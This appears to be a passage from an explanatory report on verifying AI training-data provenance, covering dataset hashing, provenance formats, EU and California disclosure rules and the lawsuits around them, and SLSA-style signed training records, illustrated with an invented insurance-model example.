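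Some data doesn't exist until training begins, because in some methods the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the model trains on the best ones. Before the run, the trainer can commit only to the starting questions, the software and the random seeds. The trainer has to hash the answers as the model produces them rather than rely on regenerating them from the seeds later, because small differences in arithmetic between machines can change the text.

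### Hashing at training speed

Someone could alter the data after the trainer has hashed it but before the model reads it. *Sentry* closes most of this gap by hashing each record when it reaches the graphics processor. Training programs shuffle records and mix several suppliers' data in one batch, so the records don't arrive in the order used to build a Merkle tree. For datasets, the system therefore uses a lattice hash, which adds the record hashes together instead of pairing them, so the result is the same in any order. The program keeps a running total for each supplier and, after the last batch, compares it with the total the supplier signed.

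The tests used 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, divided among 16 suppliers. With batches of 32 records, the check took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the images, and 5% for the texts. When an ordinary processor did the hashing, the check took 41% and 76%. Increasing the number of suppliers from 1 to 128 made the check about 15% slower. These results suggest that it would be practical for a trainer to check its data every time it uses them, although the test sets were at least 20 times smaller than the one in the example and much smaller than those for large models.

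One drawback of this method is that the program compares the totals only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on any altered record. A sum is also easier to attack than a tree, because a supplier of many records can search for a different set with the same total. Such sums usually need to be much longer than an ordinary hash, and the 64 bytes in *Sentry* seem short for data from suppliers the trainer doesn't trust. The system also hashes images before the program randomly crops and rotates them, so the total doesn't exactly cover the data the model trains on.

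More importantly for the insurance company, *Sentry* assumes that whoever runs the check is honest, so it protects the trainer from altered deliveries but doesn't protect the company from a dishonest trainer. Berghoff also warns that his method doesn't show that the data is free of manipulation.

If the trainer uses a secure hash function, a signed dataset root is as hard to forge as a signed model hash. It proves that the dataset's records existed in this form when the trainer signed the root. It doesn't show where the records came from or whether the trainer used them to train the model.

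## Recording where the data came from

The insurance company needs an origin record to find out who wrote the million letters and how the trainer got them. An origin record lists the source of a batch of data, who collected it and when, the licence or consent that covers its use, and every change made since collection.

Someone has to record where the data came from when it arrives. *Fine-Tuning Dataset Provenance* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post for engineers, describes what usually happens when nobody does. Six months after release, a regulator asks which training examples came from users who have since withdrawn consent, and the team searches a spreadsheet, a chat archive and old emails for the answer. If the trainer has mixed three suppliers' letters in one file without marking which supplier each came from, even an honest team may never be able to separate them.

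### What the formats hold

A trainer can choose among several standard formats, which overlap a good deal but serve different readers.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for listing what a software product contains, gained a dataset profile with version 3.0 in 2024. The profile has fields for the data's originator, download location, method of collection, later processing, known biases and sensitive personal information. An author who doesn't know whether the data contains sensitive personal information can enter "no assertion" instead of yes or no. SPDX also separates the declared licence, which the data's publisher states, from the concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. If a supplier says its data is free to use but the trainer finds a restriction in the terms, the record can show both.

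CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, began with the same purpose. It lists datasets as components next to the model that uses them, marks sensitive data, and records who owns and looks after each dataset. It can also give a component's pedigree, meaning the earlier components it came from.

Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset so that programs can find and load it. Its records give the dataset's creator, licence and file layout, and can include a SHA-256 hash for each file. Hugging Face generates Croissant records automatically for many of the datasets it hosts, but these records repeat whatever licence the uploader entered.

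The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its provenance standards for businesses that buy and sell data. The standards cover a dataset's issuer, place and date of origin, method of generation, licence, and intended use, and where to find the consent documents. They are the closest match to what the insurance company's lawyers want to know.

### One record, filled in

Suppose one supplier, called Marlow Archives, sold the trainer 200,000 of the million letters. The record below, invented like the rest of the example, uses fields that most of these formats can hold in some form.

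| Field | Entry | What a program can check | What rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 200,000 letters and their root hash | The count, and that the letters match the root | Nothing |
| Source | Claims departments of three named insurers | That the field isn't empty | That the letters came from those insurers |
| Collector | Marlow Archives | Marlow's signature, if it signed the record | That Marlow collected the letters itself |
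| Collection dates | March 2022 to June 2023 | That no letter bears a later date | The dates themselves |
| Licence | Contract of 12 January 2024, allows model training | That the contract file matches its hash | That Marlow had the right to grant the licence |
| Consent | Section 9 of the insurers' customer terms | That the document exists and matches its hash | That the writers accepted the terms, and that the terms cover training |
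| Changes | Marlow took out names and policy numbers | Whether obvious names and numbers remain | That Marlow changed nothing else |
| Parent dataset | None | Nothing | That the letters don't come from an earlier dataset |

A program can reject this record if a field is empty, a date is impossible or the letters don't match the root. But it would accept a record from a supplier that had copied all 200,000 letters from a competitor, because that supplier can still fill in every field.

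Nearly everything in the last column depends on Marlow, so Marlow should sign those entries and the trainer should sign only for its own work on the letters. The company then at least knows whose word it is taking. It could get better evidence by running the spot check described earlier and asking the three insurers whether the sampled letters were theirs. The insurers have the originals and no reason to protect Marlow, so they are far better witnesses than anyone who signed the record.

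### How often the records are wrong

The best-known count of errors comes from an audit published in October 2023 by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers. The audit covered 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, which together held more than 1,800 text datasets. It compared the licences shown on popular hosting sites with those the datasets' creators had chosen. The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than 50% of the licences they gave were in the wrong category. The correct licence was often stricter than the one on the site. By checking the original papers and web pages, the auditors reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%.

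People still cite these rates as if they were current, including tianpan.co, which also gives the sample as 44 datasets when it was 44 collections of datasets. The audit measured licence labels on hosting sites in 2023, for text used in fine-tuning. It shows that a trainer who copies the licence from a download page into an attestation has a poor chance of recording the correct one. It did not measure how often developers sign false statements, and no comparable figure for signed lineage attestations seems to exist.

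In December 2024 the initiative published a second audit, of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, this time tracing where their contents came from. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but more than 80% of the source content in the widely used ones carried a ban on commercial use. A researcher can gather texts from sites that forbid commercial use and release the collection under a permissive licence. An origin record that gives only the collection's licence would then be accurate but omit the sites' ban.

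### Origins inherited from another dataset

SlimPajama shows how a source can become hard to trace within a few steps. The chip company Cerebras released this text dataset in June 2023 with 627 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. Cerebras made it by filtering and removing duplicates from RedPajama, a dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens from the company Together. Some of RedPajama's books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that a developer had taken from a pirate site. Removing duplicates would not by itself remove these books, because it leaves one copy of each.

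In 2024, researchers at Adobe described SlimLM, a family of small language models for document tasks on phones, and said that the models' initial training used SlimPajama. In December 2025, the author Elizabeth Lyon filed a proposed class action against Adobe in federal court in California. She alleges that SlimPajama is a copy derived from RedPajama and therefore contains Books3, so Adobe trained SlimLM on pirated books, including hers. Adobe has described SlimPajama as an open-source dataset that Cerebras released. In naming the dataset, Adobe did not concede that it had infringed anyone's copyright.

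The dataset publishers documented the path from Books3 to SlimPajama. Cerebras's page for SlimPajama refers users of the books portion to the Books3 licence. Adobe's researchers documented the last step, from SlimPajama to SlimLM. Lyon alleges that her books were in the data Adobe used and that Adobe broke the law by using it. An origin record could help establish whether her books were in the data, but not whether Adobe broke the law.

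Hashes would not have revealed the connection, because filtering changes them, so the record for the new dataset has to name its parent. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the body behind a standard for signing images and video, explains how to do this in a signed manifest that lists the earlier dataset as an "ingredient". If the only change was lossless compression, a recipient can decompress the parent and compare the result. For a dataset like SlimPajama, the recipient would have to obtain the parent and repeat the filtering. That is no longer possible for the books portion of RedPajama, which went offline after copyright complaints.

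In *Tiny model, full provenance*, Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) describe an attempt to record such chains from model to source. Their project, Apache Sourcelume, consists of a metadata format, a registry that stores and serves the records, and tools that produce a record while a dataset or model is being built. One type of record covers a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody. A second type, for models, refers to the dataset records by fixed identifiers and gives the number of tokens from each dataset and its share of the total. The producer must also mark its disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed.

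That last field is an improvement because the producer has to state whether the list covers all the training data. Sourcelume does not test whether that statement is true, and Nierbeck and Goodyear say Sourcelume is not a certification authority. They hope people will find errors by looking up records and comparing them.

As of November 2026, the evidence is modest. The project has tried its dataset format on a Danish text corpus, using tables from the corpus's own report. This shows that the format can hold the information, but it doesn't test whether the report is accurate. For models, the project offers a public sample project. A tiny model is the easiest case because one team can know every source. Nierbeck and Goodyear assume that producers in general "know exactly what they trained on", which seems optimistic after SlimPajama, since a developer can know a dataset's name without knowing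 what is in it.

### The summary that EU law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The duty applies to open-source models too, and covers every stage of training from the first run to fine-tuning. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

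The amount of detail depends on the type of source:

- For public datasets, the provider names and links each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text or images.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it states only that such licences exist and whether the data is text, images, audio or video.
- For other private datasets, it gives names if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
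- For data from its own web crawlers, it names the crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For user data and synthetic data, it states which of its services or which AI models the data came from.

The provider also describes how it respected opt-outs from data mining and how it removed illegal content. It gives the total size of the data only as one of three ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so SlimPajama and a dataset ten times as large would fall in the same range. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed exact figures for size and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling on broad ranges.

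The insurance company's lawyers would learn very little from the template. If it applied to their model and Marlow had the right to license its letters, the trainer would tick "yes" for licensed data and "text" for its type, and would not have to mention Marlow. A provider that trained on SlimPajama would name it and add a link, because the template treats a ready-made collection as a single dataset. Anyone looking for Books3 would have to trace SlimPajama's sources themselves. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model reports only the data used for the modification and names the original model. A fine-tuning run as small as the one in the example would probably not make the trainer a provider, since the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing used to train the original model.

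The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, demand corrections, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Commission states that the office will not check whether particular works were in the training data. The office can act on an empty field or an evasive answer, but it would need evidence from elsewhere to detect a source missing from a plausible list.

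### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the first systematic assessment, found only five summaries in January 2026. One of these, for Microsoft's Phi-4, was not presented as an EU summary, but its layout resembled the template. The researchers divided the template into 242 questions and scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to the important questions. One evaluator scored the summaries and another checked the scores. Each summary received a transparency grade, for how clear and complete its information was, and a usefulness grade, for whether readers could find, understand and act on it.

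Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, did best, with an A and an A+. The summaries for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Polish model Bielik and the image model Bria 3.2 each received a B+ for transparency. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered the question of whether public data had gone into training by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. The framework includes correctness, but an evaluator who has only the document can catch a contradiction or an answer in the wrong field, not an omitted source. Bria's summary received an A for usefulness, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that Bria had relatively little to disclose because it reported using only licensed data. A false summary with every field filled in could have received the same grade.

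Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) complained in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers had still published no training-data summaries in March 2026. That changed as enforcement approached. By early August, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which two of the three belong, had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries by December, 64 of them graded. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Mistral have all published at least one.

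| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
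| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could not find one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls this list preliminary. Developers may disagree with some entries, since one summary can cover several models with identical training content.

In August the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. OpenAI's later *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't name them either. Its field for domain names lists types of site, such as technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and it doesn't specify which of the archive's many editions OpenAI used. OpenAI answered the question about licences from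 rightsholders with "Other", rather than yes or no, and added a note about broad partnerships.

Some of OpenAI's answers are also hard to interpret. It ticked "no" for training on users' interactions with the model but "yes" for training on data from its other services, giving ChatGPT as an example. A reader who stopped at the first box might conclude that OpenAI had not trained on people's conversations. OpenAI also gave the crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, which starts more than two years before the company existed. In its California disclosure, it said its data collection started around 2018. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the use of older material that somebody else had crawled, but a reader can't tell from either document.

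In late August 2026, the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They included companies that had not published the training-data form. A company that ignores a formal request risks a fine.

### California's version

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It covers systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics in the law, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, the collection dates, any purchases or licences, and whether the data contains copyrighted material, personal information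 or synthetic data. The law applies to companies of any size and to anyone who materially changes a system by fine-tuning it. If the insurance company's customers in California can use the model, the trainer may well have to publish a summary.

AB 2013 does not assign any agency to check summaries against the data. It also sets no penalty of its own, though it was expected to be enforced through California's unfair competition law, according to a state legislative committee's analysis. The state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

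OpenAI and Anthropic both published disclosures when the law took effect, but neither named any datasets, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. They gave broad categories: public information, data from partners, data from users or human evaluators, and synthetic data. OpenAI stated that its datasets include data that "may be protected by copyright". Readers can't tell from these disclosures whether a developer used a particular book or letter.

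Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that longer lists would help much, because they wouldn't explain why a developer chose some data and rejected other data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), from researchers at Stanford, compares these rules to nutrition labels and argues that their designers paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to make developers accountable for their choices. The insurance company's lawyers have a narrower question, which a complete list of sources would mostly answer.

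### The trade-secret objection

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI claims that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation and compel it to speak, contrary to the Fifth and First Amendments, and that the law is too vague. Even a partial account of its sources, it argues, could show rivals which data to collect.

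California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The state regards the summaries as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly, because they give customers factual information about a product that helps them compare systems. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the law. It argues in its brief, summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that large technology companies control what the public can learn about systems that now shape much of online life.

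On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He ruled only on temporary relief and left the constitutional questions open, although Orr calls the ruling a denial of xAI's legal challenge. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Until it does, developers still have to publish their summaries.

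The trade-secret objection is strongest for the exact data mix and filtering methods, which developers spend a great deal of money to work out. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 expressly requires developers to disclose the mix. The objection is weaker for the names of public datasets and crawled websites, since a rival can already download the same pages, though a list would still save the rival some work. The published summaries consist of phrases such as "publicly available data", which seem unlikely to reveal any secret.

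A trainer that wants to keep its data sources secret can still write a full origin record, publish only a signed hash of it as a commitment, and show the record itself to a customer's lawyers or a court under a duty of confidentiality. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires such a hash, but the insurance company can require one in its contract.

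## Signing a record of the training run

A dataset root identifies the exact million letters the trainer means, and an origin record gives their sources, but neither connects the letters to the model. The trainer needs a training record to do that. This is a signed account of one training run that lists the data, code and settings used and the hash of the resulting weights.

Software developers already sign records like this for ordinary programs and call them build provenance. The machine that builds a program can sign a statement of which code it used and which file it produced, so a user can detect a program built from different code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that specifies what these statements must contain and recommends the in-toto format, which model signatures also use.

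In 2023, Google compared training a model to building software and proposed using SLSA for models. In this comparison, the dataset, the base model and the code are the inputs, and the weights are the output. Sigstore's *model transparency* project shows how to produce records of the training run for models trained through GitHub Actions or Google Cloud, which run automated jobs for customers.

### A record for the insurance model

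The record below covers the trainer's fine-tuning run. Like the rest of the example, it is invented, and it shows only the first and last four characters of each hash.

| Entry | Value | SLSA field |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Model folder, root hash 91c4…e07a | subject |
| Type of run | Fine-tuning, template version 2 | buildType |
| Settings | 10,000 steps, 100 letters per step, one pass, random seed 42 | externalParameters |
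| Code | Training repository, commit 5d20…b8f3 | resolvedDependencies |
| Dataset | 1,000,000 letters, root hash 3fa9…c612 | resolvedDependencies |
| Base model | Root hash b77e…4d10 | resolvedDependencies |
| Software environment | Container image, hash e8d5…20af | resolvedDependencies |
| Platform | The cloud service that ran the job | builder |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:10 to 11:25 | metadata |
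| Log | Hash of the training log, 07bc…913d | byproducts |

The output hash ties the record to the model the company holds. A model signature lists a hash for each of the five files, so the trainer needs one more hash to identify the whole folder. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing a root hash over the signed list, so that other documents, such as SLSA records, can refer to the model by a single value. The dataset entry also uses a single root hash, copied from the lineage attestation, so both documents refer to the same million letters.

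A real training run has dozens of settings. SLSA advises producers to keep as many as possible in a file next to the code, so that the commit hash covers them and the recipient has less to check. It also tells recipients to reject a record that contains a setting they don't recognise. That seems sound for training, because an unfamiliar setting could be the address of a second dataset.

### Who signs the record

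The trainer's own staff could fill in the table and sign it. The company would then have to trust them on every entry, because nothing stops them from typing in a different dataset hash. SLSA puts such a record at Build Level 1, the lowest of its three levels, which requires a program to generate the record automatically but doesn't require a signature. The standard describes records at this level as trivial to forge. An automatic record still catches mistakes, such as a training script reading last month's folder, because the record will contain last month's hash.

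At Level 2, a hosted service runs the job, then writes and signs the record. An employee now has to attack the service to falsify the record, although this may be easy according to SLSA. Level 3 requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the customer's code and to prevent one run from influencing another. Forging a record then requires exploiting a flaw in the service that most attackers could not exploit.

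The company also has to decide whether it trusts the service, including its hardware and the people who run it. SLSA requires recipients to accept only particular pairs of signer and platform. For example, a recipient can accept Google's signature on a record from Google's build service but should reject it on a record from GitHub's.

Training complicates this division because the trainer may own the graphics processors and connect them to an outside service. Under SLSA's guidance, the trainer's machines are exempt from the level's requirements if the service writes the whole record and uses them only for computing, but not if they supply facts for the record. They will often supply the dataset hash, since they read the data. A record signed by a well-known service could therefore depend on the trainer for its most important entry. The company should ask which entries the service established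 itself.

A large developer can also run its own platform and protect itself against individual employees. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google does this. Google's internal controls, from which it developed SLSA, prevent any one person from changing the code it runs without approval. For models, Google was introducing signed records that tie each model to the automated account that trained it, so that an insider could not replace the weights unnoticed. These controls help outsiders only as far as they trust Google, because Google runs the platform and controls the keys. SLSA states this limit and offers no remedy against a malicious producer of closed-source software.

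### What the recipient can do with it

As with the model files, the signature shows who is responsible for the record and reveals any later edit. If the trainer also has to enter every record in a public log, the company can find a second, conflicting record for the same model.

The fixed format also lets a program check the record. The company's deployment script can compare the output hash with the model files, the platform with a list of approved services, and the dataset root with the one in the lineage attestation. These comparisons catch careless errors and clumsy fraud by revealing contradictions between documents, but a trainer that controls all the documents can make them agree.

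The base-model entry is better evidence because another organisation published that model. The company can download it, check the publisher's signature if there is one, and compute the hash. Suppose the trainer had first trained the base model on 50,000 undisclosed letters and then started the recorded run from the result. If the service computed the hash of the model it loaded, the hash in the entry would not match the published model's.

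Records become more useful when there are many of them. In the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Maruseac describes loading them into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps dependencies between artifacts. If Marlow Archives turned out to have copied its letters, the trainer could mark that dataset as unusable and get a list of the models trained on it. Maruseac presents this as a goal, perhaps a few years away. The list could be incomplete, since GUAC can find only models whose records name the dataset.

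### Data that the record leaves out

SLSA distinguishes between the instructions a run receives from outside and the files it fetches. At Level 3, the list of instructions must be complete, but the list of fetched files is only "best effort" at every current level.

Suppose the training script contains a line that downloads 5,000 more letters from a private storage account. The service runs the script, and its record lists the million letters but not the 5,000. The signature is valid and the run meets Level 3, but the record is incomplete. The record contains the hash of the code, so an auditor with access to that exact version could find the line. The auditor would then have to work out every address the code might open, which is harder than reading a list of inputs.

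The record can also list data that the trainer never used. SLSA allows the customer's code to take any steps, so a script could fetch the million letters, ignore them, download weights trained elsewhere and save those as its output. Even an honest platform's record is therefore evidence that the data was used in training only when combined with a review of the code.

Both problems exist for ordinary software, but Chaudhuri and colleagues explain why they are worse for training. Engineers often train a model in improvised steps across several systems, with no central script that records them all. Specialised hardware makes it harder to isolate a run from its surroundings. Restarting a long run is expensive, so many training tools let engineers add new data or code while it is under way. The insurance model took a little over two hours to train, so its trainer could start again, but a developer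 several weeks into a run has much more reason to add data midway.

Chaudhuri and colleagues compare three ways of recording what a training run reads. The first is to add logging to the program libraries that load data and save models, but this misses anything the code reads another way. The second is to collect the infrastructure's own logs of every file access, which cover much more, but it is often hard to tell which dataset a low-level entry belongs to. The third is to run the job in a sandbox, where the code can open only inputs listed beforehand.

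Of the three, only the sandbox prevents the training job from reading undeclared data, so it best supports a claim that the record is complete. In the example, the service would supply the million letters, the base model, the code and the container image, and cut the machines off from the network. The trainer could still hide 5,000 letters inside the container image, but the record includes the image's hash, and an auditor could demand the image and open it. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the sandbox the ideal, and note that an organisation would have to require it for every training job. They also found it difficult to add record-keeping to existing training workflows.

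SLSA's first draft had a fourth level that required something close to this, with every input listed and any unlisted input blocked. The current version, 1.2, mentions these requirements only as possible additions. A company that wants a closed run therefore cannot ask for it by citing a SLSA level and has to state the conditions in its contract.

### When the record is missing

Most models will arrive with less evidence than this. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes handling the gaps with an admission gate, a checkpoint that every outside model or dataset must pass before anyone trains on it, fine-tunes it or puts it into service. The gate checks for six kinds of training claim, which cover the data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware, and the run's times, logs and output. The producer signs these claims and ties them to the artifact's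 hash.

The gate first checks that the files are in an allowed format, because some older formats can run hidden code when someone opens them. It then verifies any signatures and training records, and scans the files for malicious code. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons. In the paper's main example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity and in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by repackaging the files or supplying a signature. If a trial run in isolation then detects an attempt to connect to an unknown server, the gate blocks the model.

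Quarantine is a sensible response to missing evidence, since a blank dataset entry may mean only that the trainer uses old software. The insurance company could quarantine the model, ask for the dataset hash, and release the model once the hash arrives. The company should respond more harshly if the record contradicts the files. For example, if the output hash in the record belongs to a different model, the company should block the model until the trainer explains why.

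When there is no trustworthy record, Tan and colleagues fall back on safe formats and scanning. These reduce the danger from malicious files but don't show whose letters the trainer used, and the gate has no other substitute for the lineage record. If the publisher never answers, the model stays in quarantine or somebody grants an exception. Tan and colleagues plan to count these exceptions. A high number would suggest that staff treated the gate as a formality.

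They have not tested the gate. Their four-page position paper describes a future evaluation with three scenarios: a compromised software package, malicious files from a model-sharing site, and models with hidden backdoors. None involves a false statement about training data. They intend to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules, so a gate that quarantined everything would score 100%. The planned count of false alarms on harmless models would reveal that problem, but not whether the gate can detect a convincing false claim about lineage.

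### Why the chain breaks at fine-tuning

The lawyers also want to know whose letters went into the base model, but the trainer's record is of little help. Fine-tuning, like quantization, produces new files that the publisher's signature doesn't cover. The trainer's record contains the base model's hash but describes only the trainer's two-hour run. The company needs a record of the much longer run that produced the base model from that model's publisher.

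SLSA does not require a signed record for the base model. A Level 3 record does not cover the level of the inputs, so a fine-tuning run can meet Level 3 even if nobody knows how the base model was made. This was deliberate, because if every input had to reach the same level first, work would have to begin with the first component in the chain and everyone further down would have to wait. Recipients can instead judge each input separately. For models, they can do this only as far back as the first publisher that has not signed a record.

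Signature chaining, the second of the Coalition for Secure AI's three maturity levels, links each model to the artifacts it came from. The Coalition expects that some suppliers will lack the necessary attestations, and recommends fallback procedures that preserve a partial check. The insurance company could verify the chain as far back as the base model's hash and mark everything before that as unknown.

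Contributors to the model-signing project have proposed that the signature and SLSA record of a fine-tuned or quantized model be independent of its parent's, and that a bill of materials, a list of the model's components, describe the ancestry. This makes sense for signatures because the two models share few or no bytes, and a recipient can check the child without first finding the parent's signature. The drawback is that the child's signature and SLSA record can pass every check while the ancestry depends on a list that the trainer wrote. A recipient who cares about ancestry should insist that the trainer sign that list too, and compare the parent's hash in it with the base-model hash in the training record.

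In July 2026 Maruseac said that the project's members were still discussing how to combine a model's signature with other claims about the model, such as a signed statement that model B is a quantized version of model A.

SLSA's draft *Dependency Provenance* could repair part of the chain. It describes a record that an organisation creates each time it takes in a component from outside. The record gives the component's hash, the results of any scans and the time of the check, and it can refer to the supplier's own build record if the organisation has verified one. The trainer could sign such a record on the day it downloaded the base model, which would show which files it received and what it checked. If the base model's publisher had never released a training record, the trainer's record would have none to refer to.

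### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in an AI system. SLSA's documentation compares the equivalent list for ordinary software to the ingredient label on food, and build provenance to the hygiene rules that make the label credible. A bill of materials can give each dataset's licence and supplier, while a training record may give only a hash. However, a platform can produce the training record instead of the trainer.

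Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that organisations will need these bills to manage the risks in their AI supply chains. They also say there is little agreement on what a bill should contain. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published guidelines in 2026 with 48 fields, which they call minimum elements but do not make mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson object that optional fields cannot serve as a minimum, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

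Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter list and divide the dataset fields into two groups by difficulty. They consider the name, version, hash, licence and direct supplier achievable now. The second group, which needs more work before anyone can standardise it, contains the underlying sources, the earlier datasets, the country of origin and the processing history. The insurance company's lawyers would mostly look there. They also say that the developers of many of the largest commercial models treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want such gaps recorded explicitly as "known unknowns", which at least lets a buyer tell a withheld source from a forgotten one.

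Uptake is hard to judge because nobody seems to have counted the bills in use. Friedman and Leiserson call practical implementation "nascent". They cite several companies that sell tools or services for creating the bills, at least two open-source projects that offer similar tools, and more than one major contractor that claims to use the bills internally. This shows that tools exist and some suppliers expect demand, but not that buyers regularly receive the bills. Bills for ordinary software are much further along, and one tracker listed 88 standards and regulations for them by June 2026.

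### What is in use and what is still a plan

Signing model files is the only one of these practices with clear evidence of large-scale use. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper describes three levels that an organisation could work through. Its one case study is NVIDIA, which reaches the first level by signing the files of every model in its catalogue. The paper gives no comparable example for the second or third level, and in September 2025 support for signed training records was still a goal for the common signing tool.

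The SLSA record format for ordinary software is mature, has working tools, and can be used by a trainer today. But SLSA version 1.2 covers only builds and source code. It has no separate requirements for datasets, so the record lists a dataset as another input, on the same "best effort" basis as a downloaded software package.

Dataset signing has been a stated goal for years. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that Google was investigating dataset signing and had not decided whether to record only a dataset's address or to hash every item in it. When OpenSSF (2025) released the OMS specification in June 2025, it listed training-data sources among the details it wanted to add to the signature format. In July 2026 Maruseac still listed signed datasets as future work, although he expects them to need almost no change to the tool, which already treats a model as a folder of files.

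Version 2 of OMS must first reduce the number of signature files. Today each file holds one claim, so a model that has gone through many steps could arrive with a few files of weights and dozens of files of signatures and attestations. Maruseac's group wants to put all the claims in one file, and first considered giving each signed claim its own line. However, someone could delete a line without invalidating the remaining signatures. Signing the whole collection would reveal the deletion, but each new claim would require signing everything again. Under either design, the insurance company can list the documents it expects in its verification policy, so that its software treats a missing training record as a failure.

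The most complete design on paper also has the least supporting work. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an internet standard for a chain of signed statements. The chain starts with a Merkle root of the training data and continues through the weights, any quantized version and the deployed service to each answer the model gives. Each statement contains the hash of the one before it, so a customer who received a strange answer could follow the chain back to the dataset root.

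The links connect documents, though, and prove nothing about the training itself. In Sharif's sample statement, the claim that all the data is licensed is a single field with the value "true". The design also links a quantized model to its original but has no statement for fine-tuning. The statement about a model's weights refers to one set of training data and has no field for a base model, so covering the insurance model would require an extension. Sharif published the proposal in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it. Its expiry date was 2 October 2026.

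## Training inside attested hardware

A signed training record is only as reliable as the platform that produced it, and whoever runs that platform may be able to falsify the record. Trusted execution environments reduce this dependence on the platform. Each is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and that can issue signed reports on the software loaded in it. Checking such a report from another computer is called remote attestation. The processor signs this report, unlike a lineage attestation, which the trainer signs.

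Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so ordinary training software is much easier to run inside.

### From loaded software to signed weights

Suppose the trainer fine-tunes the insurance model in one of these confidential virtual machines. It packs the operating system, the training code and the libraries into one image. The run then goes as follows:

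1. The server loads the image, and the processor hashes it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The training code reads the base model, the settings and the letters, and hashes them.
3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
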